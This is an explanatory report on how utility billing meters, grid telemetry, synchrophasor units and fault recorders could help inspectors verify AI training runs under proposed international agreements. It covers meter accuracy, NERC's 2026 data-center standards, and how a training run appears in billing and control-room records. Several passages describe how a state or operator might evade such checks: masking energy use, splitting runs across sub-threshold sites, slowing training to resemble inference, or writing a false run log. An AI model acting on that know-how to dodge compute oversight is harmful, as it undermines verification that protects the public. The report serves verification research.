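# Utility and Grid Records as Evidence of Data-Center Power Use

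## What electricity records could show an inspector

Utilities and grid operators keep records of the electricity that flows to their customers. Utilities use these records for billing, and grid operators, which balance supply and demand on the high-voltage network, use them to run the system and settle accounts for what each party took or supplied. Data centers that train AI models are now among the largest customers on these networks, and several research groups have proposed using electricity data to help check compliance with an international agreement on AI training. Such agreements are still proposals. Typically, the owners of large data centers would declare their facilities, and an outside inspector (many papers write "verifier") would check that the declarations were true and complete.

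Large-scale AI computing needs a lot of electricity, and a data center that buys it from the grid receives it through a meter it does not own. An inspector could therefore check the data center's power use without relying only on its own figures. However, the meter records energy used to train a model in the same way as energy used for anything else.

### Power, energy and a 100 MW example

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity at a given moment, according to *Energy and power* from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's grid regulator. It is measured in watts, and a megawatt (MW) is a million watts. Energy is power added up over time. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb that uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. A data center that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh).

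A data center that draws a steady 100 MW for 90 days while training a single model uses 216,000 MWh (100 MW × 2,160 hours). *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives a typical American household's average draw as about 1.2 kilowatts, so this site draws as much power as about 83,000 homes.

A utility could record the 216,000 MWh as three monthly bills of 72,000 MWh each, 2,160 hourly readings of 100 MWh, or 8,640 fifteen-minute readings of 25 MWh. The bills show much less about when the site used the power. A bill for 72,000 MWh is equally consistent with a site that drew 100 MW all month and one that drew 200 MW for 15 days and then stood idle. Hourly readings would clearly distinguish the two.

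The example site is modest by 2026 standards. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW, Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824 MW. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data-center figures are estimates of capacity for computing hardware and exclude cooling. Epoch AI expects about 80% of such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A campus may use less power than its capacity, and it may divide its chips among many jobs, so a reading of 900 MW for the whole campus does not by itself mean a 900 MW training run.

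### From the power plant to the meter

According to the EPA, the US environmental regulator, electricity reaches most customers in three steps. High-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances from the plant, substations lower the voltage, and distribution lines carry it to homes and businesses.

Large data centers often connect directly to the high-voltage network instead of through local distribution lines. The California Public Utilities Commission notes that a direct connection is uneconomical unless the customer uses large amounts of energy, and the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026) reports that large users in many cases do connect this way. Parshall estimates that a typical distribution line leaving a substation carries roughly 6 MW, so a 100 MW data center would need about seventeen of them. Readings on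 a dedicated high-voltage connection cover only one customer, so an inspector does not have to separate that customer's demand from its neighbors'.

Resources for the Future's *Electricity 101* defines utilities as the owners and operators of the lines. Some also own power plants. Where a customer's wiring meets the network, the utility installs a sealed billing meter that records the energy used in fixed intervals, commonly between 15 minutes and an hour. The grid operator may be a separate body with its own instruments and substation readings. In California, for example, the utilities lead on connecting new data centers while the grid operator leads on planning the transmission network, according to the California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026). Everything on the customer's side of the connection is "behind the meter", including the servers, the cooling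 plant, and any batteries or generators, and the utility does not measure it directly.

A data center keeps its own power records. It can meter the units that supply power to its servers, and software can read power counters on the chips. These records can be far more detailed than a utility's. But the operator owns the instruments and stores the files, so an inspector who doubts the operator has to doubt the records too.

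A utility reads the meter so that it can bill the operator. The utility loses revenue if the reading is too low, and an operator buying 216,000 MWh has reason to complain if it is too high. Two parties with opposed interests have therefore looked at the number, usually long before an inspector asks for it, and the operator ordinarily can't edit the utility's copy. For these reasons, the utility's record deserves more weight than the operator's, though the case is weaker where one government controls both companies and wants to cheat.

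That independence comes with a loss of detail. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes the electricity meter as a deliberately coarse boundary between two industries. It records cumulative use at low resolution, and the utility doesn't learn which devices draw the power or why. For most of the grid's history nobody needed to know, because the demands of millions of small customers averaged out to a smooth, predictable total.

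### Training and inference

An AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. The chips process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust the weights to improve the model, apply the adjustments and start on the next batch. They repeat this for weeks or months, and the whole process is called a training run. Inference is the computing a trained model does to answer users.

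Training draws heavy power for so long because it requires an enormous amount of arithmetic, even when split among tens of thousands of chips. Parshall estimates that NVIDIA's H100, which researchers commonly use as a reference chip, needs about 1 kilowatt in practice, including its share of the server around it. Epoch AI assumes by default that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40% at peak. A 100 MW site could then run roughly 75,000 H100s. Because chips are expensive, an operator using that many to train one model has little reason to leave them idle before the run is over.

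Unlike ordinary computers, tens of thousands of chips in a training run operate "in lockstep", as Bashir and colleagues put it, so the facility behaves electrically like a single machine. Power dips across the site when the chips stop calculating to exchange results, and it recovers when they resume. This regular rise and fall, often about once a second, is called the iteration cadence. Larger swings occur when a run starts, saves its progress or recovers from a fault. Demand from inference depends on when people send requests, and Bashir and colleagues describe it as smoother, with a daily rhythm.

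Lockstep also explains why developers have preferred to train at a single site, since the machines exchange updates so often that distance slows them down. Parshall describes newer methods in which separate groups of chips each work on their own copy of the model and compare results only occasionally. Such a run could be spread over many sites, so no single meter would record all of its electricity use.

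### Three questions for an inspector

The most natural use of a utility's records is to check whether a declared facility ran when, and as hard as, its owner said. If the owner of the 100 MW site declares a 90-day run, the inspector can compare the declared dates with the hourly readings. A total of 108,000 MWh would mean that the site averaged half the declared power over the period. A month of readings near zero would support a claim that the owner had switched the chips off.

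Low readings are more informative than high ones. A site that never drew more than 20 MW could not have kept 75,000 H100s busy, whatever software they ran, unless it had its own power supply behind the meter. Almost any workload could explain a draw of the full 100 MW.

The energy total cannot show whether the computing was training or something else, since 90 days of inference on the same chips could use a similar amount. An inspector would have to look at the pattern of the power draw, measured far more often than a billing meter does. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies the problem with a mathematical model of a facility's power. Its standard case is 20 samples a second, or 18,000 readings for every one from a fifteen-minute billing meter.

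An inspector may also want to use electricity records to look for computing that nobody declared. Parshall calls this the problem of completeness, which means accounting for every chip capable of training a model. Correctness is a separate problem, and means that the known chips are doing what their owners declared. If a whole site is undeclared, the inspector has no declaration to compare with the records and may not know where to look. Undeclared computing could also be at a declared site. If a site takes 130 MW from the grid but its declared work needs only 100 MW, the operator would have to explain the other 30 MW.

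Suppose an inspector arrives in September to ask about a training run in March. By then the chips are doing other work or have been moved, the finished model is a set of files that the operator can copy and move, and the operator has had six months to alter its own logs. But the utility received the March meter readings in March and used them for a bill that somebody paid, and the readings may also have gone into the grid operator's accounts. Anyone who wanted to falsify the readings later would have to alter all of those records and make them agree. A routine record made at the time, even a crude one, can therefore be more useful to an inspector who arrives months later than a detailed reconstruction.

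### Energy monitoring in proposals for AI agreements

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the idea, reviews ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers. It lists energy monitoring among the "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods that one state can use on another without its permission. The inspecting state might obtain grid data by espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices, and would then convert energy into an estimate of computing. As a precedent, the paper cites economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were too high.

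Wasil and colleagues thought coarse measurements might catch only large violations, and that a state could evade them by masking a data center's energy use or putting the data center inside a power plant. They also wanted verification to give early warning, before a state had gained a meaningful advantage from cheating. Records that an inspector reads months later could expose a broken promise, and the prospect of exposure might deter some cheating, but they would not give early warning because the model would already exist.

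*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several supporting uses for electricity data. Intelligence agencies could study power grids for signs of large undeclared sites. According to the paper, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Inspectors at a known site could use "power accounting", which compares the power the declared chips should use with the actual draw. A mix of older and newer chips, or of AI chips and ordinary ones, would make the comparison difficult. Power readings could also help confirm that a data center had shut down, provided the inspector knew about its backup generators.

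They preferred to base an agreement on tracking chips from the factory onward rather than on any of this, because few companies make chips and a state could probably hide a data center too easily. They also doubted that an inspector could tell training from inference by power draw alone. A state might run its training 20% slower to make it resemble inference, and they thought a determined state could tolerate the delay. They suggested letting an inspector review the code once while recording the power it used, then compare later readings with that baseline.

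Power meters have a more central place in Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They set out six largely independent layers of verification, and one of them relies on physical sensors, such as power meters, outside the chips. The sensors would support "compute accounting": the inspector estimates all the computing a site did, subtracts the work that the operator has declared and the inspector has checked, and sees whether enough is left over for a violation. One version estimates the number of operations N directly from power:

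N = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt

P(t) is the power the chips draw at time t, and e(t) is the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. P is easy to measure, but e is hard to determine because it depends on the type of chip, the temperature and above all the work the chip is doing. Baker and colleagues say that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, and that its utilization, the share of its theoretical speed it achieves, can range from below 1% to around 90%.

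The 100 MW example shows the effect of this uncertainty. An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If 75,000 of them achieved half of that, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training, they would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. At a quarter of the rated speed, the count would halve, but energy use would probably fall by less, because chips also use power to move data and lose some to leakage.

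Whether the error matters depends on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four draft agreements that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. Under either assumption, the example run is far over the two lower limits and under the highest. A 300 MW site training for the same 90 days at half the rated speed would perform just under 10²⁷ operations, and an inspector could not tell from energy alone whether it had exceeded that limit.

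Baker and colleagues propose installing the meters specifically for this purpose and protecting them against tampering. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) also notes that such sensors could be installed in existing data centers. Baker and colleagues say that a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole site, while precise readings from each chip might require redesigning the servers.

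Electricity records that utilities already hold require no new hardware and cover the months before an inspector had any right to install monitoring equipment, but someone has to hand them over. Koopmanschap and Barten find power monitoring among the tools for detecting hidden sites in five of the eight proposals they review. They point out that it requires the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against a state that does not want to be inspected.

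## The instruments that record a data center's power

A large data center's grid connection can have four kinds of instrument besides the billing meter. Control-room telemetry (SCADA) sends power readings from a substation to the grid operator every one to several seconds. A synchrophasor unit (PMU) records voltage, current and phase many times a second, with timestamps from a satellite clock. A power-quality meter does ordinary metering and also captures the electrical waveform at a high sampling rate. A fault recorder stores waveforms sampled at a very high rate when a disturbance triggers it. A large site that buys its power will have a billing meter and usually some telemetry. The other three are less consistently installed, although North American regulators moved in 2026 to make disturbance recorders standard at large computing sites.

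All of these instruments measure power quickly. They differ much more in which readings they store, and an inspector who arrives months later can use only archived readings.

### Inside the billing meter

The 100 MW example site might take its power at 138,000 volts, with roughly 420 amps in each of three wires. No meter can accept that directly, so voltage transformers scale the voltage down to about 115 volts, and current transformers scale the current down to a few amps. If their ratios are 1,200 to 1 and 120 to 1, the power at the meter's terminals is 1/144,000 of the actual power, and the meter or the billing software multiplies by 144,000 to correct for this.

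If the current transformers have a ratio of 600 to 5 and a clerk enters the multiplier for 800 to 5, every reading will be a third too high, but the pattern of the readings will look normal. An inspector relying on a meter therefore needs its installation and test records as well as its data.

According to Parshall, the meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second (up to 32,000 times on some newer models), multiplies them to get power, and adds the result to an energy register that runs continuously, like a car's odometer. It does not store the samples, but at the end of each interval it logs the energy used since the last entry. In some older installations, the meter instead emits a pulse for each fixed quantity of energy, and a separate recorder totals the pulses for each interval.

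Each total gives only the average power over its interval, so short events barely change it. If the site dropped from 100 MW to 60 MW for one second, the 15-minute average would fall by 40 MW divided by 900, or about 44 kW. The "peak demand" on a bill is also an average. Parshall cites a Pacific Gas and Electric tariff that uses the highest 15-minute average in the month, and a Georgia Power tariff that uses the highest 30-minute figure from the current month and the previous eleven.

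Some meters can store much more if the utility sets them up to. One common commercial model can log power once a minute, and another can log it every three seconds and stream its waveform at 3,000 samples a second. Parshall found no US utility that streams sub-second data from commercial meters outside pilot projects. A utility that changes the setting later can't recover samples the meter has already discarded.

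### From the meter to the grid operator's accounts

The meter uploads its interval readings in batches. Pacific Gas and Electric, for example, posts 15-minute data for non-residential customers daily. The utility's software then validates the readings. It typically looks for missing intervals and implausible jumps, and checks that the interval totals add up to the change in the meter's running register. The utility fills gaps with estimates, which it normally flags. An inspector should ask for the raw readings and the flags along with the final figures, because an estimate is not evidence of how much power the site actually used.

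The grid operator enters validated readings into its accounts through a process called settlement. Suppose a supplier bought 95 MWh in advance for a certain hour and the meters show that its customers used 100 MWh. The grid operator charges the supplier for the other 5 MWh at that hour's price. If corrected readings arrive after the first calculation, the grid operator runs it again, so several versions of the same hour's records may exist.

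Settlement gives an inspector a second copy of the meter reading, so an error such as a wrong multiplier at the meter would appear in both copies. Whether the grid operator's records show the site separately depends on how the site buys its power. If it buys directly from the wholesale market, the grid operator may hold an account for it alone. If a utility buys on its behalf, the grid operator may have only a total for the utility's whole territory, in which case only the utility can identify the site's share. Some large connections have a second "check" meter, which provides another measurement, although it may share transformers with the first.

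Europe uses similar intervals. The European Union's 2019 electricity regulation sets a 15-minute settlement interval, with temporary exemptions. German network operators have long recorded quarter-hour readings for customers who use more than 100,000 kWh a year, an amount the example site uses in an hour. In China, the 2016 edition of the industry's metering code, DL/T 448, calls for meters of the 0.2% class, and current and voltage transformers of the same class, where customers settle at 220,000 volts and above. If utilities follow these rules carefully, a large site's billing record in any of these places would have roughly the detail and accuracy of an American one.

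Interval metering is also widespread among smaller customers. According to federal figures that Parshall cites, 84.7% of the 20.66 million commercial meters and 80.9% of the 1.04 million industrial meters in the United States in 2025 were advanced meters, which can record electricity use at intervals and report it remotely. In 2020 the shares were 61.6% and 58.1%. These figures count meters by capability, because the federal table does not report which interval each utility chose. Coverage matters a great deal in a search for undeclared computing among ordinary businesses, but little for a declared 100 MW site, which a utility could hardly bill without interval data.

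Most installed meters could not provide much faster readings. Parshall reports that first-generation advanced meters can record at most once a minute without new hardware. Newer models can calculate power every second, but an industry estimate put them at about 4% of US smart meters in 2021. Many meters also share a slow radio network. Itron, a large meter maker, says a device on its network can typically send one small packet every few seconds, and neighboring meters must share that capacity.

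### Telemetry, synchrophasors and fault recorders

Control-room telemetry shows operators the state of the network as it changes. A device in the substation measures power, voltage and current, and the control system polls it every few seconds. Each reading covers a single moment, whereas a billing meter records the total energy that passes through it. A grid operator can estimate energy by adding up telemetry readings, but the estimate misses any changes between polls. The archive may also contain fewer readings than the live feed, because many control systems save a new value only when the reading has changed by more than a set amount.

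The accuracy of telemetry depends on the device that feeds it, often a protection relay, which is mainly meant to disconnect a faulty line. Parshall quotes one manufacturer's tolerance for current as 0.5% of the reading or 0.2% of the rated current. Energy Queensland, an Australian utility, accepts errors of up to 5% in the power readings of its protection devices. On a 100 MW load, a 5% error would be 5 MW, 25 times the error of a 0.2% billing meter.

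A synchrophasor unit measures the size of the voltage and current and the position of each in its cycle, against a clock that all such units share. Engineers can then compare distant parts of the network at the same instant. They can also calculate power from the readings:

P = 3 · V · I · cos(θ)

Here V and I are the voltage and current on each of three evenly loaded wires, and θ is the angle between them. The international standard for these instruments allows a combined error in size and timing of 1% in ordinary steady conditions. If the voltage and current were both 1% too high, the calculated power would be about 2% too high, or 2 MW at the example site. Billing meters are much better for measuring a total.

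Synchrophasor units are valuable for their speed. Parshall reports that many modern relays can produce synchrophasor readings between 1 and 60 times a second, and one electricity cooperative found that the function cost nothing extra on many relays it already owned. Getting the data out is difficult because a full stream from one relay at 60 reports a second needs 61.2 kilobits a second, slightly more than a typical serial port carries. Storage is less of an obstacle, since 90 days of that stream would take up about 60 gigabytes. A utility with suitable links and a reason to keep such a record could do so for every large data center on its network.

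Utilities and large customers install power-quality meters to investigate voltage dips and distorted waveforms, which can damage equipment. Some of these meters are also used for billing. The two models that Parshall cites have an accuracy class of 0.1%. Either the utility or the customer may own the meter, so an inspector has to ask who installed it before treating its record as independent.

Fault recorders are the fastest of the five instruments in routine use on transmission networks, but they usually save very little data. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. A draft of one, *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements* (2022), sets a minimum of 16 samples per cycle, or 960 a second on a 60-hertz grid. The recorder must trigger on unusual current in the neutral path, and on low voltage or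 high current in the main wires. An acceptable record can cover just two cycles before the trigger, three after it and the last cycle of the fault, or about a tenth of a second. A data center could train a model for three months without setting off any of these triggers.

Many fault recorders also make a slower, continuous recording, called dynamic disturbance recording, which commonly stores 30 or more values a second. This is much more useful to an inspector than the fault-triggered recording because it does not depend on a fault happening at the right moment.

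| Instrument | What it measures | Speed | Accuracy | Usual owner | What goes into the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | Energy | Thousands of samples a second inside; one total every 15 to 60 minutes | Class 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.5%, before transformer error | Utility | Interval totals, with flags on estimates |
| Control-room telemetry | Power, voltage and current at each poll | One reading every one to several seconds | Varies with the device, from under 1% to several percent | Utility or grid operator | Readings over time, sometimes only the larger changes |
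| Synchrophasor unit | Size and phase of voltage and current | Usually 1 to 60 reports a second | 1% limit on total error in each quantity | Utility or transmission owner | Timestamped stream, where the link can carry it |
| Power-quality meter | Energy, waveforms and voltage disturbances | Up to thousands of samples a second; trends every few seconds on some models | Class 0.1% on good models | Utility or customer | Trends and selected waveforms |
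| Fault recorder | Voltage and current waveforms | At least 960 samples a second when triggered; often 30 or more values a second continuously | Coarser at normal load, because its transformers must handle fault currents | Transmission owner, sometimes the customer | Short clips, plus the continuous recording if fitted |

### Accuracy and the ability to see a change

A meter's accuracy class limits how far its reading may differ from the true value under test conditions. A class 0.2 meter may be wrong by up to 0.2%, so a reading of 100 MW could be off by 200 kW. That is enough power for about 150 of the estimated 75,000 H100s at the site. Over the 90-day run, the error could reach 432 MWh out of 216,000 MWh. Measuring for longer doesn't reduce the percentage error much, because a meter that reads 0.2% high in the first week will probably read about 0.2% high in the last.

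The accuracy class covers only the meter, and the transformers that feed it add their own errors. If the current and voltage transformers each had an error of up to 0.3%, the worst case for the whole chain would be about 0.8%, or 800 kW. If the errors were independent, they would more likely combine to about 0.5%. An inspector who uses only the meter's nameplate figure could therefore underestimate the uncertainty severalfold.

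An inspector may care less about the exact total than about whether the load changed, and for that a fixed error hardly matters. As Parshall points out, a meter that reads 1% low shows a 26 kW step as 25.7 kW. What hides a step is scatter, meaning random variation in the readings of a steady load. Parshall measures scatter with a statistic called the Allan deviation, which compares average readings in successive windows of time:

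σ = √(½ · mean of (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)²)

Here xₖ is the average reading in window k. Any constant error appears in both windows and drops out of the difference.

Parshall found no published measurement of this scatter for grid instruments, so he estimated it from existing data. Two class 0.5 meters on opposite sides of one transformer at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) measure nearly the same flow, about 1.2 megavolt-amperes (voltage times current, which here is somewhat more than the real power). He fitted one meter's readings to the other's using one week of data from March 2025, allowing for a constant difference, a difference in scale and the transformer's losses. He then applied the same fit to two other weeks, one in March and one in July. The remaining scatter was 0.11 to 0.26 kilovolt-amperes, or roughly 0.02% of the load, which is about 25 times smaller than the meters'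 rated error.

The test is good because the July data were not used in the fit, but it covers only one pair of meters on one campus. It would also miss any constant error, which the fit would absorb, and any errors common to both meters, which would cancel. Parshall got a similar result from two research-grade synchrophasor units at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. He found no comparable measurements for protection relays, fault recorders or the current readings of ordinary synchrophasor units, so those instruments may not perform as well.

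If a meter at the 100 MW site also had a scatter of 0.02%, that would be 20 kW, the draw of about 15 H100s. In practice, much larger swings in the load would hide a change that small. At Caltech, a load of about 1 MW jumped by 30 to 53 kW roughly once a day, and a data center a hundred times larger may vary by megawatts in normal operation.

Suppose the operator hides a 500 kW block of servers at the example site. If the block runs for the whole 90 days, the metering chain's error can be large enough to conceal it. If the operator switches it on halfway through, the readings rise by 500 kW regardless of any fixed error, and the inspector must distinguish that rise from the site's ordinary variation. A record at 15-minute intervals is enough to show a lasting increase, but it can only place the start within a quarter of an hour.

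### What large data centers have

Until 2026 NERC did not regulate data centers as a group, and the instruments at these sites depended largely on local connection agreements. An earlier version of *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements* applies to regional grid coordinators and to the owners of transmission lines and generators, but not to customers. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-002-5* (2023) explains that the coordinators decide where continuous disturbance recording is necessary, while transmission owners select the substation locations for fault recording. A recorder near a data center might have been installed because of the center or because of a nearby power plant. If several customers share the line it monitors, its record would combine their loads.

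NERC is concerned about data centers because large computing sites have disconnected from the grid together when the voltage dipped, and because their demand can swing within seconds. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that such events leave "little or no room for real-time responses". Engineers need high-speed records from the sites to work out what happened. An inspector checking compliance with an AI agreement could later use the same records, although NERC's concern is unrelated to such agreements.

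On May 4, 2026, NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a Level 3 alert, its most serious type. Under the sixth of its seven "Essential Actions", transmission owners should install fault recorders at computing sites or get access to recorders already there. The equipment should record continuously at a lower resolution and switch to a higher one when triggered. The transmission owner may agree with the regional coordinator on which sites need it. NERC left the sampling rate, triggers and length of storage to be settled for each facility, so two compliant sites could produce very different records.

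The first Essential Action may interest an inspector just as much. It says that grid planners should collect information on what each facility is for, with AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining among the examples, and a percentage for each use where a site has several. Planners should also ask for:

- the expected minimum and maximum demand by season
- the share of power that goes to computing equipment
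- how fast the load can rise and fall
- any on-site generation, and when the site expects to switch to it

These statements come from the owner and describe expectations, not what the site did on a given day. They would still give an inspector a second declaration, made to a different body for a different purpose. An owner who told the grid planner that a site was 80% training but told the inspector that it was all inference would have to explain the discrepancy. The alert also says that planners should review the connection again if a site's purpose changes, such as when a cryptocurrency mine is converted to AI training.

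The alert states that it creates no mandatory obligation and that NERC will not penalize companies that ignore it, although NERC's July update describes the seven actions as ones that companies "must implement". Companies did have to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3.

### The move to binding standards

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards in the United States, wanted more certainty than voluntary timelines could offer. On July 16, 2026, it ordered NERC to file standards for computing loads by December 31, to write rules for registering the companies responsible for those loads, and to file a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a summary for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, reports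 that six days after the order, about 3.8 gigawatts of data-center demand dropped off the network of Dominion, an American utility, after a fault that the network had cleared normally.

NERC released three draft standards in August, which it lists in *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026). CLO-001 covers connection studies and modeling data, CLO-002 covers operating data and communications, and CLO-003 covers protection and disturbance monitoring. According to Meier, CLO-003 would require three kinds of recording at each qualifying site:

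- the times at which circuit breakers open and close, including breakers for on-site generation
- fault recording on all three wires
- dynamic disturbance recording on all three wires

The second and third would take place on the high-voltage side of the site's main transformer or at its common connection point, where the readings cover all the power the site draws through that connection. The responsible company would have to synchronize the clocks, repair failed recorders and hand over data on request.

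NERC adapted much of this from its monitoring rules for wind and solar plants. NERC (2024) notes that earlier investigations recommended one-second telemetry from those plants as well as fast recordings. Meier mentions no equivalent telemetry in summarizing CLO-003. Under CLO-002, grid operators would instead specify the data they need for real-time monitoring, and data-center owners would have to supply it. CLO-001 would require owners to report the expected use or behavior of their computing equipment and to update their modeling data at least every 13 months.

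The weak point for an inspector is who does the recording. CLO-003 would make the owner of the main transformer responsible for recording faults and disturbances, and at some sites that owner will be the data center. The party under inspection would then control the detailed recordings, as it does the site's server logs. An inspector could still check the total against the utility's billing meter, but not the second-by-second detail.

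Smaller sites would also fall outside the rules. In May NERC was considering registration for loads of 20 MW or more connected at 60,000 volts or higher, but the August draft raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100,000 volts. By the estimate given earlier, a 45 MW site could run more than 30,000 H100s and still be exempt. An owner could not avoid registration by dividing a single site's supply among several connections, because the draft counts them together. However, a developer could spread a training run over several separate sites that were each below the threshold.

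The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) gave the same 50 MW and 100,000-volt thresholds and noted that NERC's board and federal regulators still had to approve the rules. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The monitoring terms described here come from the August drafts, and NERC may have revised them before filing. Meier advised companies to prepare for implementation from 2027, so for training runs in 2026 or earlier, an inspector would have to rely on whatever instruments each utility had already chosen to install.

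## What billing and control-room records show of a training run

An inspector examining a past training run will usually have the utility's interval readings and perhaps the grid operator's control-room telemetry. If the run occupied most of a site, these records can show when it started and ended, and when it had longer interruptions. They are much weaker evidence of how much computing the site did, because the same amount of energy can power very different numbers of operations.

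### How far the power moves

A site's power draw changes most when a run starts, when a fault stops it for minutes or hours, and when the software pauses to save a checkpoint (a copy of the unfinished model from which the run can resume).

Most published measurements of these changes come from inside the servers. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) logged the power draw of the chips in one eight-chip server while training a small language model. The H100s averaged over 600 watts each while training and just over 100 watts while saving a checkpoint. If all 75,000 H100s at the 100 MW example site paused together, a drop of 500 watts each would cut the load by about 38 MW, to roughly 60 MW. The cooling plant and the processors, memory and fans around the chips would keep drawing power, but Morrison and colleagues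 measured none of these.

A longer stop would reduce the load further. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that an eight-chip H100 server draws 1.8 kW when idle, compared with an average of about 7.7 kW in the heaviest training jobs. With every server at the example site idle, the load would fall to between 22 MW, if cooling power fell in proportion, and 42 MW, if cooling power did not fall at all. The examples below use 30 MW.

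*EasyRider* (2026) gives a larger figure, reporting that big clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second. The lower end is close to Newkirk and colleagues' finding that an idle server draws 77% less power than a busy one. Those servers could not drop 95% without switching off, though other hardware may behave differently. Batteries and power supplies between the servers and the meter can soften a fast drop.

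The start of a run is less abrupt. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of processors and H100s ten times a second. Power rose over about three minutes as each job loaded its model and data. These jobs adapted an existing language model on at most 64 H100s, so a much larger run could take longer. When they trained an image model on 64 H100s, power varied between about 12 and 48 kW and dipped lowest while the software tested the model's progress. They modeled the power use of the rest of the facility instead of measuring it.

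### The same run in four kinds of record

These measurements do not show how long a checkpoint pause would last at the example site. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) cites Meta's report that each of the 16,000 H100s training its Llama 3 model saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes at a checkpoint. The time needed to save that data depends on the storage system. The table assumes a 30-second pause at 60 MW, a ten-minute restart at 30 MW and a 12-hour outage at 30 MW.

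| Event | Monthly bill (normally 72,000 MWh) | Hourly reading (normally 100 MWh) | 15-minute reading (normally 25 MWh) | Telemetry every four seconds (normally about 100 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | Lower total in the first month, with no date | Dated to the hour | Dated to the quarter-hour | The ramp itself, in about 45 readings |
| 12-hour outage | 1.2% lower | About 12 readings near 30 MWh | About 48 readings near 7.5 MWh | 10,800 readings near 30 MW |
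| Ten-minute restart | 0.02% lower | One reading of 88 MWh | One reading of 13 MWh, or two shallower dips | 150 readings near 30 MW |
| 30-second checkpoint | Under 0.001% lower | 99.7 MWh | 24.7 MWh | Seven or eight readings near 60 MW |

A monthly bill is more useful if it includes peak demand. If the run starts on the eleventh day of a 30-day month and raises the load from 30 MW to 100 MW, the bill comes to 55,200 MWh, about the same as for a steady 77 MW. A recorded peak of 100 MW would rule out the steady load, but it would not show when the load changed. Peak demand would also distinguish the two sites in the earlier example that had identical bills of 72,000 MWh.

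The load factor, which is the ratio of average power to peak power, can be used to calculate the longest time the site could have been idle. If the peak was 100 MW and the load factor was 0.98 over a 30-day month, the site used 1,440 MWh less than it would have at constant full load. It therefore can't have spent more than about 21 hours at an idle load of 30 MW. This calculation requires the peak from the same month, but some tariffs carry a peak over from earlier months.

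Hourly readings show the plateau and any long outage clearly but leave short events ambiguous. A reading of 88 MWh could mean that the whole site stopped for ten minutes or that a sixth of its chips were idle for the hour. Fifteen-minute readings narrow this down. If the stop fell within one interval, that interval's reading would drop by almost half while the readings before and after it stayed normal.

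Checkpoints are barely detectable in a 15-minute record. One 30-second pause lowers a reading by 1.3%, well above the scatter of a good meter, but a change in cooling could have the same effect. Regular checkpoints are even harder to see. If the software saved every five minutes, each interval would contain three pauses, and the record would show a steady, slightly lower load of 96 MW.

Telemetry recorded every four seconds can show a single pause in training if the archive keeps enough of the readings. Power also swings much faster than this during each training iteration, so one low reading may only have caught the chips exchanging results. Seven or eight low readings in a row are better evidence of a pause.

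These records would be most useful alongside the operator's own log of the run. Suppose the log lists a start date, two long outages and forty restarts, each with a time. An operator could probably invent a log that fitted three monthly bills, but matching 8,640 quarter-hour readings from the same period would be much harder without having seen them. An operator with its own copy of the meter data could write a false log to fit, so an inspector should ask for a log that the operator handed over or locked against changes during the run.

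A customer's planned power use may provide a third record to compare. According to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), utilities compare planned with actual use in intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and a customer that strays too far from its plan may pay a penalty. A site that told its utility to expect 100 MW from a certain date has left evidence of what it intended.

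### Sites with several jobs, and smoothed loads

This example is unusually easy to interpret because one run fills the site. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility as a changing set of jobs, each occupying a block of servers for hours to days. If a 30 MW run ends just as another 30 MW job begins, the hourly readings barely change.

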